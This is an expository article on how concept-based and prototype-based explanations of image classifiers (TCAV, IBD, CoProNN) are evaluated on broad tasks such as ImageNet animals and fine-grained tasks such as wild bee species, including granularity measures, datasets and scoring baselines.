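# Evaluating concept-based and prototype-based explanations of image classifiers on broad and fine-grained tasks

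## What is explained, and what makes a task broad or fine-grained

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "mud turtle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which make predictions through long calculations on numbers that have no names. Concept-based and prototype-based methods are two ways of explaining these predictions to people. A concept-based explanation names visual properties that a person would recognise, such as stripes or a curved beak. A prototype-based explanation shows examples, often small parts of images, that resemble parts of the image being classified. Researchers test both kinds of method on broad tasks, where the classes differ in overall shape or kind, and on fine-grained tasks, where the classes are close variants of one category, such as bird species or car models.

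### From image to class score

The backbone is the part of the network that turns an image into features. Its output is a feature map: a grid with one feature vector, a list of numbers, for each region of the image. ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 regions with 2,048 numbers for each. Many classifiers then average these vectors over the grid, which leaves a single feature vector for the whole image. The final layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a class score from it:

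$$s_c = w_c \cdot \bar{z} + b_c, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{r=1}^{S} z_r$$

Here $z_r$ is the feature vector of region $r$, $S$ is the number of regions and $b_c$ is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Because averaging is linear, the score equals the average of $w_c \cdot z_r$ over the regions plus $b_c$, so anyone with access to the network can calculate each region's contribution. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) uses this layout to describe ICE, a method that splits feature maps into a few recurring patterns and reports each pattern's contribution to a class score.

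In common ResNet backbones, the vector for each image region draws on most or all of the image, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. A vector at the position of the beak can therefore carry information about the wing, so any explanation that points at a part may misidentify where the evidence came from.

A classifier's label alone gives a user nothing to check. Early explanation methods added a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, which shows where the evidence is but not what about that region mattered. *CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) adds a sentence of the form "this is class A because concepts X and Y are present and Z is absent". For the wild bee *Andrena bicolor*, the correct explanation is that "fuzzy orange" and "smooth shiny dark brown" are present and "fuzzy yellow with black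 stripes" is absent. Someone who has never heard of the species can check this against the photograph.

### Concepts, concept vectors and prototypes

The literature has no single definition of a concept. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) by default takes a concept to be a notion that people can describe in natural language. This includes properties of a whole scene ("sunny"), objects, parts of objects ("beak"), materials, textures and colours. Kůr and colleagues formally define a concept as a function that assigns every image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

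To find a concept inside a network, a method has to tie it to something the network computes. The simplest choice is a single unit, but researchers more often use a concept vector, which is a direction in feature space. In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the user collects images that show the concept, say stripes, and random images as counterexamples. The network turns both sets into feature vectors at a chosen layer. A linear classifier is then trained to separate the two sets, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to its boundary. If a small step in this direction raises the "zebra" score, the prediction is sensitive to stripes. Other methods, such as ICE, look for directions without labelled examples, and a person then names the concepts found.

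A prototype is a stored or learned example with which the method compares a new image. In ProtoPNet, which made prototypes popular for image classification, a prototype is a vector of the same length as the feature vector of one image region. The network compares each prototype with every region of the new image, keeps the best match and computes the class scores from these matches. Training moves each prototype onto the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so the explanation can show a real image part. Concept-based and prototype-based methods overlap. Chiaburu and colleagues, for example, use pictures of concepts as prototypes. They generate pictures of each concept with a text-to-image model, and their explanation depends on which of these pictures lie closest to the new image in feature space.

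A post-hoc method, such as TCAV, ICE or CoProNN, explains a classifier that has already been trained and leaves it unchanged. A built-in explanation is part of the calculation that produces the label. Concept bottleneck models, which score concepts and predict the class from those scores, have built-in explanations, and so do part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "post-hoc concept bottleneck model" as one that takes concept vectors from a trained network and trains a new bottleneck on them. Despite its name, its explanation counts as built in, because the new bottleneck produces the labels.

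Whether explanation methods are post-hoc or built-in affects how to interpret a ranking of them. When two post-hoc methods explain the same prediction of the same classifier, any gap between their scores comes from the explanations. Comparing two built-in methods also means comparing two classifiers, which may predict different labels, so a gap between their scores can reflect the accuracy of the models as well as the quality of the explanations.

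### What granularity is, and what it is not

Task granularity is the similarity of the classes that a classifier has to tell apart. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019) observed in *Measuring Dataset Granularity* that the field had worked on "fine-grained" recognition for years without a precise definition. People usually describe a fine-grained task as one that divides an everyday category, such as "bird" or "car", into subtypes. Published comparisons often do not separate granularity from the number of classes, the level of detail of the concepts, or the visual domain.

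A task is broad or fine-grained depending on how similar its classes are, not how many it has. Places365, a collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, is broad because most pairs of its 365 classes look nothing alike, although a few are close, such as "bedroom" and "hotel room". Chiaburu and colleagues built a fine-grained task with only five classes, all of them wild bees (*Andrena bicolor*, *A. flavipes*, *A. fulva*, *Bombus lucorum* and *B. pratorum*). They chose these from 25 species because people and models often confuse them. For comparison, they also used five animals from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images: cheetah, garter snake, tiger, mud turtle and zebra. This comparison keeps the number of classes and the domain roughly constant while greatly changing how similar the classes are.

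Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) made the same separation on a larger scale in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* They compared sets of 134 classes of fungi, 183 of hoofed animals and 262 of vehicles with sets of 200 classes drawn at random from ImageNet. They called a set dense if its classes were close in meaning. Caltech-256, then a standard benchmark, was sparse. Its classes were about as hard to tell apart as 200 random ones, and significantly easier than those in many of the denser sets.

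A broad task can have detailed concepts and a fine-grained task crude ones, because the concepts' level of detail can change while the task stays the same. To explain the class "snake", Chiaburu and colleagues tried both the bare concept "chequered" and the fuller "elongated chequered reptile". La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe the units of a single network with concepts at several levels, from whole objects to parts and colours.

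The visual domain is what the images show. CUB and Stanford Cars are both fine-grained, but CUB contains birds in varied poses and Stanford Cars contains manufactured objects. ImageNet and Places365 are both broad, but the concepts that identify a tortoise in ImageNet are parts and textures of one object, while those that identify a kitchen in Places365 are mostly the objects in it. If a method does well on ImageNet and badly on CUB, the cause may therefore be that it works poorly on birds, rather than on fine-grained tasks in general.

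### Two ways to put a number on granularity

One way to measure how broad or fine-grained a task is uses a hierarchy of classes. WordNet is a lexical database that arranges nouns from the general ("entity") to the specific ("Irish wolfhound"), and Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built *ImageNet* on its structure. The lowest common ancestor of two classes is the most specific category that contains both. For "German shepherd" and "husky" it is a kind of dog, while for "German shepherd" and "dishrag" it is near the top of the hierarchy. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, define the distance between two classes as the height of this ancestor divided by the height of the whole tree. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) uses the ancestor's depth, where deeper means more similar, and *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) uses a distance proportional to the shortest path through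 the tree. Averaging any of these measures over all pairs of classes gives a figure for the whole task.

WordNet organizes categories by meaning rather than appearance, so using it for images requires evidence that the two are related. *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, by Deselaers and Ferrari, provides some, based on the image descriptors of the time. The visual distance between categories grew steadily with their distance in meaning, although for objects cropped from their background it levelled off once the categories were far enough apart. Narrower categories also varied less visually. For cropped objects, the average spread within a category fell from 0.27 near the top of the hierarchy to 0.18 nine levels further down.

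The WordNet hierarchy is an imperfect measure of how much classes differ. *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* reports that its links are denser in some places than in others, so the same number of steps can represent different degrees of difference. It also notes that a measure based only on the common ancestor gives "bicycle" and "fork" the same value as "bicycle" and "tableware". For iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, Bertinetto and colleagues used a biological taxonomy instead of WordNet, and heights in the two hierarchies are not comparable.

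Cui and colleagues measure granularity from the images themselves. They pass every image through a trained network and compute distances between the resulting feature vectors. Each class has a medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others in its class. One of their measures, which they call Fisher, is a ratio:

$$\text{Fisher} = \frac{\text{mean distance between class medoids}}{\text{mean distance from an image to its own class medoid}}$$

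Another, RankM, uses ranks. For image $i$, sort all $k$ medoids by distance and let $R_i$ be the position of the medoid of the image's own class. If $m$ is the average of $1/R_i$ over all images, then

$$\text{RankM} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,(1 - m)$$

RankM runs from 0 to 1, and in both measures a low value means fine-grained.

A made-up example with two bee species, three images each and a single feature shows the arithmetic. Species A has the feature values 0, 4 and 7, and species B has 5, 8 and 12. The medoids, 4 and 8, are 4 apart. The distances from the images to their own species' medoids are 4, 0, 3, 3, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2.33, so Fisher is 4 / 2.33 = 1.7. The images at 7 (species A) and 5 (species B) are each nearer to the other species' medoid, so they have $R_i = 2$, and the other four have $R_i = 1$. The average $m$ is therefore $\frac{5}{6}$, and RankM is $1 - 2\left(1 - \frac{5}{6}\right)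 = 0.67$.

Replacing species B with a class that has the same spread but lies 20 units further away, at 25, 28 and 32, raises Fisher to 10.3. RankM rises to 1 because every image now lies nearest to its own medoid. Moving the class another 20 units away raises Fisher to 18.9, but RankM stays at 1. RankM measures how far classes intrude on one another, so it cannot distinguish between two tasks whose classes do not intrude at all.

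Cui and colleagues chose among five measures of granularity using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images whose 20 broad classes each split into five narrower ones. They replaced the broad labels with narrow ones step by step, and a sound measure had to fall at every step. All the measures except Fisher did, and RankM fell most smoothly. On seven other datasets, the values changed with the network's architecture, but the order of the datasets stayed the same. The images used to train the network mattered more. Stanford Dogs measured as much coarser with features learned from ImageNet than with features learned from iNaturalist, while the reverse was true for the bird dataset NABirds. ImageNet contains many dog breeds and is the source of Stanford Dogs' images. Granularity measured this way therefore depends on both the dataset and the backbone.

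They also found that granularity can vary a lot within a dataset labelled "fine-grained". They could pick 46 of CUB's 200 species that were together no finer-grained than CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes such as cats and trucks. For each dataset they built one subset of very similar classes and one of dissimilar classes, each with a quarter of the dataset's classes. Such a pair would suit a test of explanation methods well, because both subsets share the same domain, kind of annotation and number of classes. Accuracy would still differ between them, since its correlation with granularity was 0.998 on the CIFAR datasets.

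### The datasets and what they allow

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes CUB, Stanford Cars, Animals with Attributes 2 and NICO. The image counts for Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers and ImageNet are the sums of the training and test set sizes listed by Cui and colleagues. The count for Places365 comes from *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026).

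| Dataset | Classes | Images | Task | Annotations beyond the class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 bird species | 11,788 | fine-grained | 312 attributes per image, 15 part locations, object masks, bounding boxes |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | 16,185 | fine-grained | bounding boxes |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 dog breeds | 20,580 | fine-grained | bounding boxes |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 flower types | 8,189 | fine-grained | automatic outlines of the flower |
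| ImageNet (1,000-class version) | 1,000 mixed | 1.33 million | broad, with fine-grained groups such as dog breeds | WordNet position, bounding boxes for some images |
| Places365 | 365 scenes | about 1.8 million | broad | none |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 50 animals | 37,322 | broad | 85 attributes per class |
| NICO (animal part) | 10 animals | 12,980 | broad | context, such as environment or activity |

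Concept labels are assigned either to individual images or to whole classes. In CUB, one crowd worker marked the attributes of each image and noted how certain they were. Most work on concept bottleneck models instead uses a reduced set of 112 concepts and gives every image of a species the same labels, which introduces further errors. Animals with Attributes 2 has only class labels, and Schlinge and colleagues kept 49 of its 85 attributes because the rest do not describe anything visible.

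The measures a researcher can compute depend on these annotations. Of the 22 measures that Schlinge and colleagues apply to part-prototype networks, some need only the model and the images, such as the number of prototypes in use or their stability when noise is added. Measuring the share of a prototype's highlighted area that falls on the object requires an object mask, and checking whether a prototype lands on the same body part from image to image requires part annotations. Checking predicted concepts against the truth requires concept labels, and checking their position requires a mask for each concept. Few datasets have such masks, so La Rosa and Gilpin use images from ADE20K, a different dataset in which people have outlined the objects, to examine a network trained on Places365.

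CUB is the only dataset in the table with part annotations, and the only one with concept labels for single images. Measures that depend on either can rank methods on birds, but not on any of the broad datasets in the table. Comparisons between broad and fine-grained tasks therefore have to use measures that need less annotation, concepts that the researchers define themselves, or judges. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) consider true concept labels infeasible at scale. In *CBX-Bench*, they had people and multimodal language models judge the explanations of the same methods on CUB, Places365 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

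### The question

An explanation method that scores higher than another on a broad task may not score higher on a fine-grained one. An entomologist who picks a method because it did best on images of zebras and turtles is assuming that it will also do best on fine-grained tasks.

Research on classifiers themselves gives reason for doubt. Deng, Berg and colleagues found that simple nearest-neighbour methods were about 10 percentage points less accurate than linear classifiers with 200 classes, but about half a point more accurate with more than 7,000. The classes in the larger sets were also more similar to one another, so the effects of number and similarity cannot be separated. Cui and colleagues kept the number of classes fixed at five and compared three methods for learning a class from a single example, using either similar or dissimilar ImageNet classes. They report that the ranking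 of the methods did not change, which is true in most of their conditions. But when training and test both used dissimilar classes, Prototypical Networks led Relation Network by 61.3% to 58.8%, and with similar classes Relation Network led by 37.4% to 35.0%.

Chiaburu and colleagues found that one method gave the best explanations for most of the five animals and another for most of the five bees. The two tasks differed in more than how similar their classes were. The bee task had ten times as many images, and its three concepts were shared between species, whereas each animal had its own concept.

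## Scoring explanations against concepts known in advance

One way to score a concept-based explanation is to write down beforehand what it should contain. Zebras are white with black stripes, so an explanation of the prediction "zebra" should rate stripes highly and every other concept low. The test needs only a list of true concepts for each class, so it works for both broad and fine-grained tasks. Chiaburu and colleagues applied it to their five animals and five bees, comparing three post-hoc methods: TCAV, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) and their own CoProNN. All three methods use example images of a concept to calculate its relevance score, but they calculate it differently.

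### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV. The user picks a layer of the network. Let $a(x)$ be that layer's output for image $x$, and let $v_j$ be the vector that separates images of concept $j$ from random ones. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is the slope of the class score in that direction:

$$S_{j,c}(x) = \nabla s_c\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_j$$

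The gradient $\nabla s_c$ lists how fast the class score changes with each number in $a(x)$. In a layer with only two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a slope of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which the slope is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{j,c} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S_{j,c}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

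If the slope towards "striped" is positive for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9.

Even a meaningless set of images yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

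"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests TCAV on four networks for which the researchers knew roughly what each had learned. They trained the networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied the share of wrong captions between networks. Testing each network on photographs without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four had relied mostly on the picture. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. This test is more demanding than checking an explanation against a list of concepts that are true of the object, because the explanation also has to match what the classifier used.

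TCAV uses only the sign of the slope, so a concept that barely affects the class score can count as much as a decisive one. At the averaged feature vector just before the final layer, the gradient is the weight vector $w_c$ for every image, so the TCAV score for a single concept vector can only be 0 or 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces large random variation in TCAV scores to this all-or-nothing count. The result also depends on the layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that TCAV indicated that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer of a ResNet-50, but indicated no sensitivity at earlier layers.

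Close classes make TCAV harder to use because the concepts that separate them are often close too. Kim and colleagues noted that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. They suggested training such concepts against each other, for example stripes against dots and meshes, instead of against random images. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and built vectors for the features that dermatologists look for in a skin lesion, using two kinds of counterexample. With random images, the linear classifiers behind the vectors were only 50–65% accurate. With lesions that lacked the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often the most similar pairs. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores.

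Concepts that often occur together cause a related error. Nicolson and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes. In one version of the data, only triangles were red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to stripes, triangles and red, although the class was not defined by colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably did not rely on red. Red scored highly because its concept vector also partly represented triangles.

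Even with clean concept vectors, TCAV tests a concept's effect on the score of only one class at a time. *Andrena fulva* and *A. bicolor* are both partly or wholly orange, so a step towards "fuzzy orange" could raise both scores. TCAV would then rate orange as important for both species without explaining why the network chose one over the other.

### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

IBD, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, takes apart the weight vector of a class instead of measuring slopes. It writes the vector as a sum of concept vectors $q_j$ and a residual $r$:

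$$w_c = \sum_j \beta_j q_j + r, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The concept vectors come from Broden, which combines several datasets in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials and textures. Zhou and colleagues used 660 of its object and part concepts. For each concept, they trained a classifier to predict from an image region's feature vector whether the concept was present there. To explain a class, IBD adds concepts one at a time, each time picking the one that leaves the shortest residual while all coefficients $\beta_j$ stay positive.

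Multiplying both sides by the image's average feature vector $\bar z$ splits the class score in the same way:

$$s_c = \sum_j \beta_j\,(q_j \cdot \bar z) + r \cdot \bar z + b_c$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one concept. For a photograph that the network classified as "living room", the largest contributions were wall (24.8%), sofa (9.3%) and table (6.25%), and the residual was 40.2%. Because the terms add up exactly to the class score, the residual shows how much of the score the named concepts do not cover, which TCAV does not measure.

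To see what happens with two similar classes A and B, subtract one decomposition from the other:

$$w_A - w_B = \sum_j (\beta_j^A - \beta_j^B)\,q_j + (r_A - r_B)$$

If both classes contain the same concepts in similar amounts, the sum is close to zero, and whatever separates the classes is left in the unnamed residuals. Requiring positive coefficients adds to the problem. Zhou and colleagues chose this constraint because people find negated concepts harder to understand, but similar classes often differ by what one of them lacks. The bees *Bombus lucorum* and *B. pratorum* are both fuzzy yellow with black stripes, but only *B. pratorum* has an orange tip, and IBD cannot present the lack of orange as evidence for *B. lucorum*.

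### CoProNN

The concept pictures for CoProNN come from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts such as "smooth shiny dark brown bee" that follow a domain expert's list of distinguishing properties. The classifier's backbone turns these pictures into feature vectors, together with a set of random images. For a new image, CoProNN finds the $k$ nearest of these vectors and counts how many belong to each concept. It repeats this with $R$ different draws of random images and averages the shares:

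$$p_j(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{|N_i(x) \cap \Omega_j|}{k}$$

Here $\Omega_j$ is the set of feature vectors for concept $j$ and $N_i(x)$ is the set of nearest neighbours in draw $i$. Chiaburu and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept and 100 draws of 30 random images. If, in every draw, 14 of a bee's 18 nearest neighbours show "shiny brown" and the other 4 show "fuzzy orange", the scores are 0.78 and 0.22. The explanation then lists the concepts that score above a chosen threshold as present and the others as absent.

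For a fine-grained task, an expert has to write the prompts, because the image model draws a common honey bee when given only the name *Andrena fulva*. The expert's list of concepts also has to distinguish every class from every other, which is difficult for species whose males and females look different. The scores are shares of the same $k$ neighbours, so when an image has two true concepts, each can score only about half.

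CoProNN's formula does not use the classifier's final layer. Changing that layer's weights so that the network labelled every zebra a tiger would leave the CoProNN scores the same. CoProNN therefore measures which concept pictures an image resembles in the backbone's feature space. TCAV and IBD measure something closer to the classifier's decision, because both use the class score or the weights that produce it.

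### Five animals and five bees

Chiaburu and colleagues wrote the true concepts of each class as a list of ones and zeros. With the concepts in the order orange, yellow with black stripes, and brown, *A. bicolor* is (1, 0, 1). They compared this list $y$ with a method's relevance scores $e$ using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(y, e) = \frac{y \cdot e}{\lVert y \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the scores are proportional to the true list and 0 if all the relevance falls on false concepts. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, so it can compare methods with different scales. The table gives the average and spread for each class. The last column shows what an explanation gets for rating all concepts equally. That column and the averages over classes are calculated from their figures.

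| Class | True concepts | CoProNN | IBD | TCAV | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1 of 5 | 0.918 ± 0.213 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.231 ± 0.001 | 0.447 |
| Garter snake | 1 of 5 | 0.996 ± 0.022 | 0.999 ± 0.002 | 0.510 ± 0.001 | 0.447 |
| Tiger | 1 of 5 | 0.972 ± 0.151 | 0.953 ± 0.301 | 0.395 ± 0.001 | 0.447 |
| Mud turtle | 1 of 5 | 0.959 ± 0.103 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.220 ± 0.001 | 0.447 |
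| Zebra | 1 of 5 | 0.936 ± 0.102 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.071 ± 0.001 | 0.447 |
| **Animals, average** | | **0.956** | **0.990** | **0.285** | **0.447** |
| *A. bicolor* | 2 of 3 | 0.783 ± 0.076 | 0.660 ± 0.254 | 0.714 ± 0.153 | 0.816 |
| *A. flavipes* | 1 of 3 | 0.993 ± 0.004 | 0.667 ± 0.745 | 0.667 ± 0.339 | 0.577 |
| *A. fulva* | 1 of 3 | 0.737 ± 0.212 | 0.925 ± 0.360 | 0.922 ± 0.118 | 0.577 |
| *B. lucorum* | 1 of 3 | 0.793 ± 0.203 | 0.764 ± 0.402 | 0.655 ± 0.083 | 0.577 |
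| *B. pratorum* | 2 of 3 | 0.764 ± 0.141 | 0.660 ± 0.254 | 0.588 ± 0.144 | 0.816 |
| **Bees, average** | | **0.814** | **0.735** | **0.709** | **0.673** |

IBD leads on four of the five animals and CoProNN on four of the five bees. TCAV comes last on average in both tasks. It is far behind the other methods on the animals but close to IBD on the bees.

TCAV's low score for the zebra is surprising, since zebras and stripes are the standard example of TCAV working well. Kim and colleagues found "striped" to be the most important concept for zebras in every layer that passed their significance test. The way Chiaburu and colleagues set up TCAV may partly explain the low score. They trained each concept vector on 30 generated pictures against 500 random images, and *α-TCAV* warns that when one class is much larger than the other, a classifier can look accurate by always choosing the larger class.

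Negative scores seem to have entered IBD's averages for three bee species, although Chiaburu and colleagues write that they set such scores to zero. The entries look like misprints, but negative scores would explain them. For *A. flavipes*, the spread of 0.745 is impossible if all scores lie between 0 and 1. With 30 test images per species, 25 scores of 1 and 5 of −1 would give that spread and an average of 0.667. The entries for *A. bicolor* and *B. pratorum* are identical, and 29 scores of 0.707 and one of −0.707 would give both species an average of 0.660 and a spread of 0.254. An explanation gets a cosine of 0.707 for naming just one of two true concepts, so IBD seems to have relied on a single concept for each of these three species. Replacing the negative scores with zeros would raise IBD's average for the bees to 0.778 and halve CoProNN's lead.

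The true concepts describe the species, not what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognised *A. fulva* by the flowers it visits, an accurate explanation would be about flowers, and it would score 0. The same problem arises with misclassified images. The bee classifier was wrong on 15% of its test images, and for their user study Chiaburu and colleagues could pick misclassified bees for which CoProNN's explanation matched the wrong species. Such an explanation may reflect the network's features well, but it scores badly against the concepts of the true species.

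### What an uninformative explanation scores

An explanation that rates every concept equally carries no information about the image, yet its cosine score is not 0. For an animal, where one of five concepts is true, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.447$$

For a bee with one true concept of three, the same empty explanation scores $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.577$. For *A. bicolor* and *B. pratorum*, which have two, it scores

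$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{3}} = 0.816$$

CoProNN's scores for these two species, 0.783 and 0.764, are lower than that. So are the scores of IBD and TCAV.

The scores from the two tasks are therefore not directly comparable. TCAV's average rises from 0.285 on the animals to 0.709 on the bees, but on the bees it is only 0.04 above the score for rating every concept equally, which conveys no information. On the animals it was 0.16 below that baseline. CoProNN's average falls from 0.956 to 0.814, and its margin over the baseline shrinks even more, from 0.51 to 0.14. The baseline is higher for the bees because that task uses three concepts instead of five and two of the species have two true concepts, not because the bees are similar.

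A score below the uninformative value does not prove that an explanation is useless. Suppose a method gives *A. bicolor*, whose true concepts are brown and orange, 0.9 for brown, 0.1 for orange and 0 for yellow. Its cosine score is 0.781, while equal ratings, which wrongly include yellow, score 0.816. When most of the concepts are true, cosine similarity rewards spreading relevance over all of them more than concentrating it on half of the true ones. This affects the methods unequally, because TCAV can rate all concepts highly at once, while CoProNN has to divide its neighbours among them. Within a class, all methods face the same baseline, so their order is still meaningful, but on the bees with two true concepts the measure favours methods that spread relevance widely. Future comparisons could avoid the problem by giving every class in both tasks the same number of true concepts out of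 the same total.

The change of leader between IBD and CoProNN also rests on very little data. If two methods were equally good and each class were a coin toss, a given method would still lead on at least four of five classes 19% of the time. Most of CoProNN's lead on the bees comes from one species, *A. flavipes*. Without that species, the averages are 0.769 for CoProNN and 0.752 for IBD. This difference is much smaller than the spreads on the four remaining species, which are 0.08 to 0.21 for CoProNN and 0.25 to 0.40 for IBD.

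Chiaburu and colleagues also tuned CoProNN to the measure by choosing $k$, the number of neighbours, to maximise cosine similarity on images outside the test set. This gave 8 for the animals and 18 for the bees. They describe no such tuning for TCAV or IBD. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for the animals, but for the bees they used one that started from iNaturalist features and was then trained on cropped bee photographs. CoProNN may benefit from features made for the domain because it depends on distances in feature space.

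### How the concept images change the answer

The animals' prompts come close to describing the class itself. "White animal with black stripes" fits only the zebra among the five. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore also tried generic concepts such as "striped", "dotted" and "chequered", first with the images that Broden provides and then with pictures that Stable Diffusion drew from the concept names. The classifier, the animals and the three methods stayed the same. These are the averages over the five animals:

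| Concept images | CoProNN | IBD | TCAV | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from detailed prompts | 0.956 | 0.990 | 0.285 | 0.447 |
| Broden images of generic concepts | 0.535 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.577 |
| Generated from generic concept names | 0.642 | 0.233 | 0.631 | 0.577 |

With the Broden images, the methods are practically tied, and an explanation that rated every concept equally would beat them all. IBD falls from first place to last when the concept images are instead generated from the concept names. Changing the concept images on a single broad task therefore reorders the methods at least as much as moving from animals to bees does. The comparison of animals and bees had to change the concepts along with the task, so it cannot show that granularity caused the change in ranking.

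A high score can also mislead. With the Broden images, CoProNN scored 0.997 for the tiger and 0.998 for the zebra, but it rated "striped" highest for every animal, including the cheetah and the turtle. Broden's striped images include real animals, such as tigers and striped fish, while its dotted and chequered images show clothing, materials or computer drawings, so a photograph of a cheetah may well lie closer to the other animal photographs than to dotted fabric.

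*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied this dependence on a broad task. It explained the same scene classifier, trained on Places365, once with concept images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, another set of labelled photographs. One simple method fits the classifier's predictions with a weighted sum of concepts. With ADE20K, this method explained "hockey arena" by concepts such as grandstand, goal and ice rink, but with Pascal it gave "plaything" and "road".

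The TCAV test used vectors trained for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors recognised their concepts well. Given one image with the concept and one without, they rated the image with the concept higher in 92% of pairs for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular. When the feature space has hundreds of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two groups of images. TCAV measures the slope of the class score along whichever direction the training found, and this slope can be positive for one direction and negative for another. A good test score for the concept classifier therefore does not show that the TCAV score is reliable.

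The surroundings of a concept in the images affect what its vector captures. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found the images that most strongly matched a vector for "car". The standard vector, trained on whole images, matched street scenes with roads and buildings as well as cars. A vector trained with outlines of the cars matched shiny car parts instead. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept images that resemble the classifier's own training data. For bees, an expert would have to label photographs of bees with and without each property.

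Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether classifiers can learn the concepts. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first and infers the bedroom from it, which is implausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They measured how well each concept and class was learned using average precision, which is high when images that contain a concept rank above those that do not, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scenes. On CUB it was 2.3% for the bird concepts and 65.9% for the species. In IBD's explanations of ten random scene classes, at least one of the five most important concepts for each class was harder to learn than the class itself, and for "bathroom" and "kitchen" all five were.

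The gap is much wider for birds than for scenes, which suggests that known concepts are a weaker basis for explanations on fine-grained tasks. But the comparison favours the classes, because their figures come from networks trained to predict them, while the concept figures come from linear classifiers on top of a fixed ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Features trained on everyday images may lack details of beaks and feathers that a bird classifier represents. This objection is stronger for CUB than for scenes, because switching to features trained on Places365 made no significant difference on the Broden concepts.

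### Generated concept images compared with real ones

CoProNN relies on generated images, which avoids the search for suitable photographs, but these images may not show a concept as it looks in reality. In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) tested this by training concept vectors on real and on generated images and comparing them by cosine similarity. They found that generated images work best for simple concepts such as textures. Even among textures, though, results varied widely for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version used in CoProNN. The paper's supplement reports similarities of 0.87 for "honeycombed" and 0.78 for "chequered", but only 0.48 for "striped". Fine-tuning the model on a few real images raised the similarity for "striped" to 0.92.

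In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) extended the test to newer image models and to the explanations themselves. They took 41 concepts, from "striped" and "leather" to "guitarist", generated 200 images of each with Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, and built concept vectors in four ImageNet classifiers. The average similarity between vectors from real images and vectors from generated images was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer image models therefore did not solve the problem, at least with one fixed prompt for textures and another for objects.

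Astolfi and colleagues also split each set of images in two and compared the vectors from the two halves. Vectors from generated images were more similar to each other than vectors from real images were, regardless of set size. This indicates that the generated images vary too little, and a vector trained on them may point in the wrong direction even though it is stable.

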